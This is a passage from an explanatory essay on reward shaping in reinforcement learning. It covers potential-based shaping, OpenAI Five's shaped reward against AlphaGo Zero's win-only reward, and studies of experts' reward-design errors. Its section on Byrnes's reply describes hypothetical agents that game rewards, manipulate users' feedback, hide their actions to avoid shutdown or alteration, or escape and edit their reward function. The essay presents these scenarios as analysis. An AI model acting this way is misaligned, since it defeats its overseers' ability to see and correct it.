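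*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reported a similar problem after adding a distance penalty to two robot manipulation tasks. Performance barely changed on a task with a ring but dropped considerably on a task with a key. The agent could already learn from the success reward when it started near the goal. It needed guidance when it started farther away, but there the distance was misleading.

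In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), hindsight replay always failed at the lifting task without favourable starting positions, while a method that added demonstrations did much better. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the agent could succeed without those starting positions if some of the targets were on the table instead of in the air. The designer's knowledge now shaped the choice of practice tasks instead of the reward.

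### Two kinds of harm

A shaping reward can do harm by changing which behaviour earns the most reward. Circling on the bicycle earned more than riding to the goal, so a better learning algorithm would only have learned to circle more reliably. A shaping reward can also steer the search away from the best behaviour without changing which behaviour is best. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, a robot that reached the end would have had the highest possible closeness score, but almost no run produced one that did.

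To tell which harm has occurred, a designer can compare the rewards for the learned behaviour and the intended behaviour. If the learned behaviour earns more, the reward is at fault and more training won't help. If it earns less, the agent is stuck, and better exploration may help. The potential theorem rules out only the first harm. Andrychowicz and colleagues' two explanations cover one harm each. The mismatch between the reward and success changes which behaviour is best, while learning to avoid clumsy shoves hinders the agent's search.

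In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) isolated the second harm. Their agent received a reward only at the end of each run, equal to 1 if it had reached the goal and minus its distance from the goal otherwise, so reaching the goal was still the best possible result. In a two-dimensional maze, agents with this reward always ended up exploiting a corridor at the top and never reached the goal. Agents trained with hindsight replay, which needs no distance reward, reached the goal in one of five experiments, and so did agents given a curiosity bonus.

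Their remedy runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. A run that misses the goal receives a reward equal to its final distance from where the other run ended minus its final distance from the goal, capped at 0. Suppose one run gets stuck in a dead end 3 metres from the goal, and the other finishes 5 metres from the goal. The second run receives −3 if it finished 2 metres from the first, and 0 if it finished 6 metres from the first. This rewards the agent for leaving a spot where its runs keep ending. The algorithm also usually ignores the run that ended closer to the goal, unless it reached the goal, so that the agent doesn't settle into the dead end. With this method the agent found the goal in all five experiments. The designer has to be able to repeat a start and a goal, but doesn't need to know where the dead ends are.

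Complete protection against the first harm may slow learning. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) gave an agent a rough plan for pushing a box with a simulated arm. The arm moved at random on a tenth of its steps, so it couldn't just follow the plan. No agent learned to reach the goal consistently when they used progress along the plan as a potential, but some did after about 300 runs when they rewarded progress directly.

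Rewarding closeness directly can change which route is best, but the best policy still ends at the goal if the agent receives a reward of 1 per step there and less everywhere else, and if the discount rate is close enough to 1 to make the journey worthwhile. If another spot gives a reward of 0.5 per step and the goal is 21 steps away, any discount rate above about 0.966 is enough. For a robot that only has to deliver a box, a slightly roundabout route may be acceptable if the reward makes the task learnable at all. Schubert and colleagues also had a better guess than straight-line distance, since even a rough plan contains information about the route.

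### Learning how far to trust a shaping reward

Instead of improving the guess, a designer can let the learner find out whether to follow it. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, multiply the shaping reward by an adjustable weight:

received reward = true reward + weight × shaping reward

The weight can differ for every state and action, and it can be negative. Training works on two levels. The lower level improves the policy using the received reward, and the upper level improves the weights using the true reward alone:

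1. Hold the weights fixed and train the policy for a round on the received reward.
2. Run the new policy and record only the true reward.
3. Estimate how a small change in each weight would have changed the policy, and through it the true reward.
4. Move the weights in the direction that raises the true reward, then start again.

The third step is the hard one because the weights affect the true reward only through the policy. Hu and colleagues try three approximations. The first traces the weights' effect through the latest policy update. A larger weight on a positive shaping reward makes the actions that earned it more likely, so if those actions also lead to more true reward than usual, the weight should rise. The second traces the weights' effect back through all the earlier updates too. The last gives the weights to the policy as an input, so the algorithm can calculate their effect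 directly.

They tested the method on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps. The true reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. They added a deliberately bad shaping reward, a penalty of 0.1 whenever the pole became more upright. Agents that received this penalty at full weight did poorly throughout training, and so did agents that used an existing method for turning arbitrary rewards into potentials. In the version where the cart could apply any amount of force, two of the new method's three variants balanced the pole for about 180 steps, close to what the same algorithm achieved with no shaping. The third reached about 130. The weights on the penalty had become negative, which turned it into a reward for straightening the pole.

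This test is easier than it sounds, because advice that is always wrong is as informative as advice that is always right once the learner knows to reverse it. Reversing random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 doesn't help, and the best variant reached about 170 steps with them. In another test, the shaping reward was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. Methods with a separate weight for each situation did best in that test, but a single weight for all situations learned faster than any of them when the shaping reward was uniformly good or uniformly bad. A designer therefore still has to guess whether a shaping reward's errors are the same in every situation.

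The method also depends on a true reward that distinguishes better policies from worse ones. Pole balancing provides this early in training, because an untrained agent drops the pole often and, with discounting, a later fall is penalized less than an earlier one. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, the upper level gets no evidence about the weights until the agent first gets out, but the agent needs guidance most before then.

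### Shaping that changes during training

Learned weights are one way a shaping rule can change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* sets out when such changes are safe. It defines dynamic reward shaping as methods that keep the task reward, add a term to it, and revise the rule for that term during training. Hindsight replay does not meet this definition because it scores a run against a different target and adds nothing to the reward.

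Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee for revised potentials covers only an added term of this form, where Φₖ is the potential in use at step k:

γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

The terms then cancel, as they do with a fixed potential. Multiplying the shaping reward by a learned weight generally breaks this form, even if that reward is a difference of potentials. Hu and colleagues' method therefore has to rely on its measurements of the true reward.

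Replaying stored experience can also break the cancellation. Suppose, without discounting, that junction A has a potential of 2 and junction B a potential of 3, and the designer later raises B to 5. An algorithm that replays an old trip from A to B and back might use the new potential for arriving at B and the old one for leaving. The round trip then earns (5 − 2) + (2 − 3) = 2 points, which gives the agent a positive cycle. Using the current potentials throughout removes the cycle, but the rewards still change with every revision, and existing theory doesn't establish how quickly a designer can revise the potentials without destabilising learning.

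The framework also includes methods that reduce the influence of a poor guess. Marom and Rosman (2018) treat the designer's knowledge as a prior belief about the reward, which counts for less as the agent gathers experience. Forbes and colleagues (2025) correct the added reward at each step so that it doesn't make an action look best when that action is worse for the true task according to the agent's own estimates. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of a curiosity bonus, while earlier corrections based on potentials did no better than exploration without shaping. However, the correction depends on the agent's estimates of the true reward, which are based on little experience early in a task with rare rewards.

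## Rewarding only the win or also the steps, in Go and Dota 2

In the late 2010s, DeepMind and OpenAI built programs that reached superhuman play in Go and Dota 2 respectively, but they took opposite approaches to using human knowledge in the reward. DeepMind rewarded AlphaGo Zero only for winning, following the textbook advice to reward the desired result and not the way to get it. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five on a reward with 21 terms, nearly all for intermediate events such as collecting gold.

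### Go with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's first Go program, AlphaGo, had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated who would win. DeepMind trained the move-suggesting network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016.

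DeepMind gave AlphaGo no points for capturing stones or holding a corner. Human knowledge therefore entered the program mainly through its initial policy, where Sutton and Barto's textbook recommends putting it. Comparing AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero tests the effect of a human starting point, and only indirectly the effect of a shaping reward.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. It had the rules, a network suited to a grid, and a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

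That score overstates how much starting from human games hurt performance, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that two changes in its design each added about 600 points to its Elo rating, a scale on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network, but started from human games and relied on some hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it by 89 games to 11.

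Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It predicted 54% of professional moves correctly, against 49% for AlphaGo Zero's network. But AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training, so accuracy at predicting expert moves was a poor guide to playing strength.

### Corner sequences found and replaced

Go players have standard sequences of corner moves, called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several of them without training on human games, including the small avalanche and the knight's move pincer. After 47 hours of training, the sequence it played most often was the 3-3 invasion, which professionals also play often. In this sequence, a player enters the opponent's corner by placing a stone three lines from each edge. AlphaGo Zero later played a new variation more often, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that it ended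 up preferring a series of corner sequences that nobody had known before.

Awarding points for following standard joseki might well have sped up the first two days of AlphaGo Zero's training, then penalized the program for finding moves better than the joseki. Rewarding skills in the order people learn them would also have been risky. Beginners learn early about ladders, zigzag chases that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

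However, a program that starts from human habits can still move away from them and make discoveries if its reward depends only on winning. Months before AlphaGo Zero appeared, DeepMind (2017) described new opening moves by an earlier version of AlphaGo, including a 3-3 invasion played much sooner than conventional theory advised.

### What OpenAI Five earned points for

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five players. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Along the way, heroes fight each other, knock down towers, and kill small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps to earn gold and experience, which make them stronger. OpenAI Five controlled all five heroes on a team. It beat the world champions, Team OG, 2 games to 0 in April 2019, with only 17 of the game's 117 heroes available.

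Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that they wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game. They rewarded what players generally agree is good and made only minor changes later. These are the main terms:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
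| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Losing the courier that carries items | −2 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Gold gained | 0.006 per unit | That hero |
| Experience gained | 0.002 per point | That hero |
| Change in health, from empty to full | 2 | That hero |
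| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | That hero |

Killing an enemy in Dota 2 brings a lot of gold and experience, both of which earn reward. Together, those rewards would have made kills worth too much, so the designers subtracted 0.6 for each kill.

By these weights, a hero that collects 1,000 gold earns 6 points, more than it earns for winning. A second rule reduces this imbalance late in the game by multiplying every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, the same gold is worth about 1.3 points. Berner and colleagues introduced this rule because heroes grow so powerful that the end of a game would otherwise dominate the learning.

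The designers of the Dota 2 system modelled the reward loosely on the potential-based method but note that the method's guarantees don't apply. The health term behaves roughly like a potential, since a hero loses about as much reward when injured as it gains when it recovers. The gold term does not, because a hero keeps the reward after spending or losing the gold.

### Making the rewards zero-sum

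If both teams earn points for gold, both can score well by collecting gold without fighting or ever finishing the game. OpenAI prevented this by subtracting the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward. Suppose one hero collects 100 gold, worth 0.6 points early in the game. Its team's average reward rises by 0.6 ÷ 5 = 0.12, so each of the five enemies loses 0.12 points, or 0.6 in total. If every hero on both sides collects 100 gold, each hero's net reward is 0. A win becomes worth +5 points to each winner and −5 to each loser.

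The subtraction cancels the reward from any loop that rewards both teams equally, but it doesn't guarantee, as the potential theorem does, that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. A team could still prefer a large lead in gold to a quick win.

A separate setting, called team spirit, controlled how much teammates shared their rewards. At 0, each hero kept its own reward, and at 1, all five received the team's average. OpenAI eventually wanted full sharing but started lower, because an agent early in training learns more easily which of its actions helped if its teammates' results don't affect its reward.

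### Some of the guidance was unnecessary

The lane penalty came from a belief about strategy. Three lanes connect the two bases, and at one stage OpenAI's agents moved as a group of five in a single lane. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two. OpenAI therefore assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and penalized it for leaving them. When Berner and colleagues later trained agents without these assignments, the agents learned roughly as well.

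OpenAI (2018) reports a similar case from its earlier work. It had added a special reward for creep blocking to the one-against-one version of the game. In creep blocking, a hero gets in the way of its own creeps to slow them down. A team member then left a two-against-two agent training over a holiday without that reward, and returned to find that the agent had learned to block creeps anyway.

One result also suggests that, once the agent was strong, it could win more often without earning more shaped reward. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero and found that the altered agent won about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues believe that training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same. They could see the difference only because they also measured how often the agent won.

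### Training on the win alone

Before OpenAI published its methods, Alex Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that it would be "insane" if the one-against-one program had learned from a reward for winning alone. He expected a shaped reward, and he was right. OpenAI later trained a one-against-one agent with a reward only for winning or losing, and it learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway through training. It reached a skill rating of 70, the level of semi-professional players, while OpenAI's best agent with the shaped reward reached 90.

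Berner and colleagues also ran a small test of a win-only reward in the five-against-five game. The win-only agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, which surprised them, although it needed far more experience than an agent with the shaped reward. It played the opening less well but coordinated its fights near the end. Its rating of 155 was far below the 254 of the version that beat Team OG, but that version had vastly more training, so the gap is weak evidence of how good a win-only agent could become.

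### Why Go needed less help

Self-play largely explains why a win-only reward worked at all in both games. A beginner in a maze may never reach the exit, but a beginner playing against a copy of itself has an even chance of winning, however badly both play. As the agent improves, so does its opponent, and the result stays informative. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* contrasts this with learning from a fixed set of examples, which limits a system to the quality of those examples.

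The agent still has to learn from the result of a game which of its moves were good, and this is harder in Dota 2. A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, while OpenAI Five chose an action about 20,000 times in a typical 45-minute game. Discounting makes the problem worse. With OpenAI Five's initial discount factor, a win 20,000 steps away counted for less than a millionth of its full value. The shaped rewards still worked at that setting because they arrived within seconds or minutes. For the win-only test, Berner and colleagues had to raise the discount factor to 0.99996, so that a win 20,000 steps away kept a little under half its value.

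AlphaGo Zero also got guidance from search. Before each move in training, it explored 1,600 continuations, using its network to pick promising moves and judge the resulting positions. It then adjusted the network to choose the moves that came out best. This gave the network something to learn from at every move, even though the only reward came at the end of the game. A shaping reward serves the same purpose, but here the guidance came from computation instead of a designer's opinion of good play. Search also improved the finished network's play, raising its Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185.

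This kind of search is much harder to use in Dota 2, and OpenAI did not use it. AlphaGo Zero could compute the exact board position each move would lead to, because it had the rules and both players see the whole board. A Dota 2 team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, and a hero has between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 in Go.

The remaining difference is the time needed to gather enough experience. By 2018 OpenAI Five was playing the equivalent of 180 years of Dota 2 every day. Training a second agent from scratch on the final version of OpenAI's system took two months. If a win-only reward slowed the full game by the same factor of ten as the one-against-one game, that run would have taken about 20 months. The time saved may have been enough to justify OpenAI's shaping rewards, even if a win-only agent would eventually have caught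 up.

### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, later generalized the lesson of Go in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to rewards based on what they call human prejudgement, where an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its consequences, which is how developers often train language models. They write that an agent trained on such rewards meets an "impenetrable ceiling" because it can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate.

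They propose grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the agent acts. A person who eats a cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward, while an expert who scores the recipe is prejudging. An AI teaching assistant could learn from its student's exam results, and a program that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

A single measurement rarely captures what a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network choose and combine measurements. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would then say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination. This resembles the two-level method for learning how far to trust a shaping reward, with the user's satisfaction serving as the true reward.

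Dota 2 fits awkwardly into this scheme. Silver and Sutton list it among the games that agents mastered with a clear reward signal, but most of OpenAI Five's reward came from players' opinions about what helps a team win. The gold was grounded, since the game counted it, but people decided in advance to reward it and by how much. Rewarding a user's step count likewise assumes that more steps make the user fitter, whether a person or a network chose that reward. A grounded reward can therefore still encode a mistaken belief about how to reach the goal, even though its measurements are free of human opinion.

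### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes researches AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he accepts that agents may gain superhuman abilities from experience, but disputes that the proposed rewards would make them safe to use. A capable agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise. One rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner.

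He thinks adding the user's feedback doesn't help, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Letting a network choose among many combinations of measurements also doesn't help if every combination leads a powerful agent to behave badly.

Designers usually deal with such failures by watching the agent, changing the reward and training again, as OpenAI did when its heroes crowded into one lane. Byrnes expects this to keep working until an agent is good enough at planning to foresee that its designers might switch it off or alter it. Such an agent could hide what it was doing, so the designers would not see the behavior they needed to correct.

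He also describes a problem that would remain even with a perfect reward. An agent that plans ahead compares plans by its learned estimates of value, which may be wrong for a kind of plan it has never tried. Normally a bad result corrects the estimate, but if the agent's plan was to escape or to edit its reward function, the correction comes too late.

An actual game supports the basic objection to grounded rewards. The boat that circled in CoastRunners was maximizing a score that came directly from its environment, with no human judging its moves. The paint shaker and the bribed examiner, by contrast, are thought experiments, and the claim about agents that hide their plans is a prediction.

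### What the two games can settle

AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that an agent can go beyond human knowledge when its reward measures the outcome. It is weaker evidence that rewards based on human judgement limit how well an agent can play, since neither Go program had such a reward. OpenAI Five's reward was at least partly based on human judgement, and it still beat the world champions. It also departed from the usual style of play, for instance by giving a lot of early gold to supporting heroes that human teams tend to keep poor. If its reward did limit it, the limit was above the level of the best human players of the time. To find that limit, OpenAI would have had to train a win-only agent long enough to see whether it overtook the shaped one.

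The games offer almost no evidence about Byrnes's objection. The rules of both define winning exactly, and the agents could only make moves in the game. OpenAI could also check its shaped reward against the number of games won, as it did when it discovered the 128 numbers that were better set to zero. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the agents of that period never moved from problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones.

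Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that agents need long-term goals to become very capable, and that they will find strategies people don't understand. Silver and Sutton see this as the main attraction of learning from experience, while Byrnes thinks it is what makes a badly chosen reward dangerous. They disagree about whether feedback from users can correct the reward in time, and neither Go nor Dota 2 involved a user whose feedback the agent had to satisfy or could manipulate.

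## Thirty experts write a reward for a simple task

The circling bicycle and the circling boat are single cases that people retell because the results were so odd, so they don't show how often a competent designer writes a reward that leads an agent away from the goal. In 2023, Booth, Knox and colleagues measured this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by giving the same small task to 30 people trained in reinforcement learning. About half wrote a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the task.

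### A grid with food and water

The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Eating relieves hunger for only one step and fails if the agent is thirsty, so drinking matters only because it makes eating possible. Drinking ends thirst, which then returns with a probability of 10% at each step. A good agent eats until it gets thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and returns to the food.

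Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced the task to study why evolution might make an animal find something rewarding even if it does not directly help the animal reproduce. They scored an agent's fitness by the number of steps it spent not hungry, but let it learn from a separate reward. They defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments. To find it, they tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They tested each function on agents that used a standard learning algorithm and lived for 75,000 steps.

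The best reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 0.5 for being neither. Agents spent most of their time hungry, so the difference of 0.04 between the first two numbers mattered most. It gave the agent a small reward for drinking, even though drinking doesn't directly add to fitness. A reward of zero when the agent was hungry and a positive number when it wasn't did very poorly, although it matches the goal exactly.

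The extra reward for drinking helped because the agent's lifetime was limited. With unlimited time, the algorithm would have found the best policy from the exact reward too. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis claim more generally that a well-designed reward can help a limited agent achieve its designer's goals, even if the reward differs from those goals.

In a second task, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps. The best reward still favoured opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to open them by the time food appeared.

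The belief that an agent needs water is correct, and a reward based on it helped, but only when the penalty for thirst fell within a narrow range. Other penalties did no better than ignoring thirst altogether. With some of them, agents avoided thirst for much longer but ate too little. Singh and colleagues found the right size by exhaustive search, whereas the people in the 2023 study had an hour.

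### One hour to choose four numbers

The 30 participants came from four US research universities and included 17 PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Experts had to have done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Each participant chose the four numbers of the reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and trained agents while thinking aloud. Shortly before the end, they submitted their best combination. The first 12 participants struggled with a 6 × 6 grid, so Booth and colleagues gave the other 18 a 4 × 4 grid.

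To judge the rewards separately from how well the agents had learned, the researchers computed a near-optimal policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's discount rate. They called a reward valid for a layout if its policy kept the agent from hunger for as many steps as the policy computed from the true reward did.

Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) were valid when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 (47%) were valid when they were in opposite corners. The corners changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so some participants may never have seen the hardest layout, though they knew the layout would vary.

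Every available algorithm could learn from the true reward alone, but 97% of participants added shaping. They had some reason to, because they could earn a $10 bonus if their agent's cumulative performance was among the top ten. That probably favoured fast learning, and shaped rewards often speed up learning on this task. Booth and colleagues also point out that Sutton and Barto depart from their own textbook advice by adding an exploration bonus to one example agent's reward.

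Judging by their remarks, most participants (83%) chose the numbers by ranking how good it was to be in each state. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over a run. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards, and note that non-experts who train agents with feedback tend to judge single actions in the same way. But at least nine of the 14 fully valid rewards came from people who ranked states, since only five participants didn't.

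### Why an agent would drink forever

Participant 25 reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and that "being not thirsty is better than being not hungry" (the study writes the states as symbols). This led to the following reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

Each number looks sensible by itself, but an agent standing at the water can collect 0.3 per step by drinking, without ever eating. A trip to the food is better only if it earns more than 0.3 per step on average.

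Suppose the agent eats for 10 steps, gets thirsty, walks to the water and walks back. It earns a reward of 1 per step while it eats. On the way to the water it is hungry and thirsty, and on the way back it is only hungry.

| | Food 3 steps from water | Food 9 steps from water |
|---|---|---|
| Eating for 10 steps | 10 | 10 |
| Walking to the water | −3 | −9 |
| Walking back | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Total | 7.9 in 16 steps | 3.7 in 28 steps |
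| Average per step | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Drinking forever, per step | 0.3 | 0.3 |

These distances are the shortest and longest on the 4 × 4 grid. Eating earns more than drinking forever when the food is close, but when it is far away, the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

The calculation leaves out discounting, the 200-step limit on each run, and the step spent drinking. It also assumes that thirst never returns before the agent reaches the food. In the far layout, thirst returns on the way about 61% of the time, and the agent has to turn back. Including the drinking step and these failed trips lowers the averages to roughly 0.32 and −0.08, so eating is only slightly better even in the near layout.

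Participant 25 was right that water matters. A hungry agent that has just drunk can expect to eat soon, so that state has a high value. But participant 25 turned that value into a reward, as in the mountain car example, so the agent can collect it again at every step.

The same four numbers would have been much safer as potentials added to the true reward. With a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that kept drinking would receive 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.003 per step, and the best policy would still be to eat.

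Knowing about the problem did not always prevent it. Participant 23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to go", because the agent would rather stay at the water than search for food. But the reward this participant chose gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

### A reward that suits only one learner

Most participants worked by trial and error, and they tried about four different rewards each on average. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error for their most recent reward, and seven of the 24 had changed a reward after seeing an agent exploit a loophole in it. Knox and colleagues had also found trial-and-error reward design in every driving study they surveyed.

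Designers who tune a reward by trial and error test it only with the learning algorithm they are using. A reward that works well in those tests may work badly with another algorithm, or with the same algorithm at a different setting. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones.

To find out how common overfitting is, they built 5,196 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty from nine possible values, leaving out obviously wrong ones. They trained ten agents with each reward and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed free of hunger. Then they changed one setting, repeated the training and compared the two rankings. To compare algorithms, which took much longer to run, they used 107 rewards that participants had written.

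| What changed | Rewards ranked | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount rate, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount rate, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm (six pairs) | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two settings agree on which of two randomly chosen rewards is better about 53 or 54 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Training ten agents per reward leaves some noise, which makes the correlations look lower than they are, but the largest differences remained when the researchers trained 1,000 more agents with each of those rewards.

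One of these rewards gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Averaged over training, agents spent about 47 of the 200 steps in each run free of hunger with a discount rate of 0.8, but about six with a rate of 0.99. One possible reason is that a reward of −1 at every step adds up to −5 at the lower rate and −100 at the higher one, so an agent whose estimates start near zero has to correct them much more at the higher rate.

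Overfitting affected the participants too. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, and retested all their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward they had tried and rejected did clearly better than their final choice with at least one algorithm. For instance, with one of the algorithms, a reward that Participant 20 rejected gave about 28 steps without hunger per run, while the one they chose gave about 0.2.

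This measure is fairly lenient, because it counts a difference of only four steps per run and a rejected reward has to do better with just one of the three algorithms. If the rejected reward has to do better on average across all three, the figure falls to 11 of 24 people (46%).

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two versions of the reward. The first defines the task and stays fixed so that designers can measure success with it. The second is a setting of the learning algorithm, which designers tune like any other. OpenAI did something similar with Dota 2, training on a shaped reward and measuring success by games won.

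### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers could also accept that they will make such mistakes and build agents that allow for them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of the goal. The robot should infer which goals would have led a reasonably competent designer to write that reward for the situations they had in mind.

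In their example, a robot has to reach a target on a map of dirt and grass. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass, and writes a reward that achieves this. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map has none. The reward therefore has no sensible value for lava, and a robot that later encounters some may drive straight in if it follows the reward literally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a possible true reward by a list of weights w, one for each feature of the terrain. The robot works out how probable each list is by Bayes' rule:

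P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is how plausible the weights were to begin with. The robot computes how it would behave on the training map under the written reward, and φ records the features of that behaviour, such as the number of steps on grass. w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if the designer really wanted w. A larger β means the robot assumes a more competent designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for all the rewards the designer could have written instead, so weights that make every behaviour score highly gain no advantage.

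Suppose two possible goals differ only in the weight they give lava, 0 in one and −10 in the other. The training map contains no lava, so the written reward leads to equally good behaviour under both goals. The robot therefore can't tell which goal is intended, and it stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start. It is much surer about grass, because a different weight on grass could have called for a different route.

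The robot then plans for the worst plausible case. Suppose each step subtracts 1 point, the direct route takes five steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour around the lava takes nine steps. If lava is harmless, the direct route scores −5 and the detour scores −9. If each square of lava subtracts 10 points, the direct route scores −25 and the detour still scores −9. The robot takes the detour because its worst score is higher.

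In simulations on small grids, this method reliably kept the robot out of the lava when its sensors could identify each type of terrain. It also worked when two sensors' readings had always matched in training but later differed. In that case, the robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. Avoiding lava was much harder when the written reward relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things the designer forgot to mention, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer would be better than always avoiding the unfamiliar.

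The 2017 experiments on this approach used no human designers. Booth and colleagues see their own results as support for the approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in some layouts and failed in others. But two of its assumptions may not hold. It assumes that the written reward produces good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind, yet five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout. It also treats the designer's errors as random, whereas most participants made a systematic error by ranking states and ignoring accumulation. An inference that modelled this habit might recover what they meant more accurately, and both groups of researchers suggest work in this direction.

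### Designing for one environment at a time

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) used the same idea to make the designer's job easier. When a designer tries to find one reward for many environments, fixing the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. Here, the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each reward as independent evidence about a single true reward, multiplies the probabilities, and plans with the average of the rewards that remain plausible.

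They tested this on people recruited online. Thirty designed rewards for grid worlds, and 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Participants set the reward's weights with sliders. On average across the two tests, designing for one environment at a time took 51% less time than designing for all of them together. In new environments, the resulting rewards also had 70% less regret, which is the true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible behaviour.

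The advantage depended on how much each environment simplified the problem. With five kinds of terrain, the method did best when each environment contained three or four. It did no better than the usual method when each contained all five, because the designer then had to balance all five at once. With only two per environment, the task was easy with either method. In Hungry Thirsty, hunger and thirst are present in every layout and only the distances change, so the method might help less there.

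Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the desired path and asked them to find weights that produced it. This let them compare the results with a known true reward, but it meant participants didn't have to decide what the robot should do. The study therefore tests how well people can turn a known behaviour into weights, not what happens when they are mistaken about the behaviour itself.

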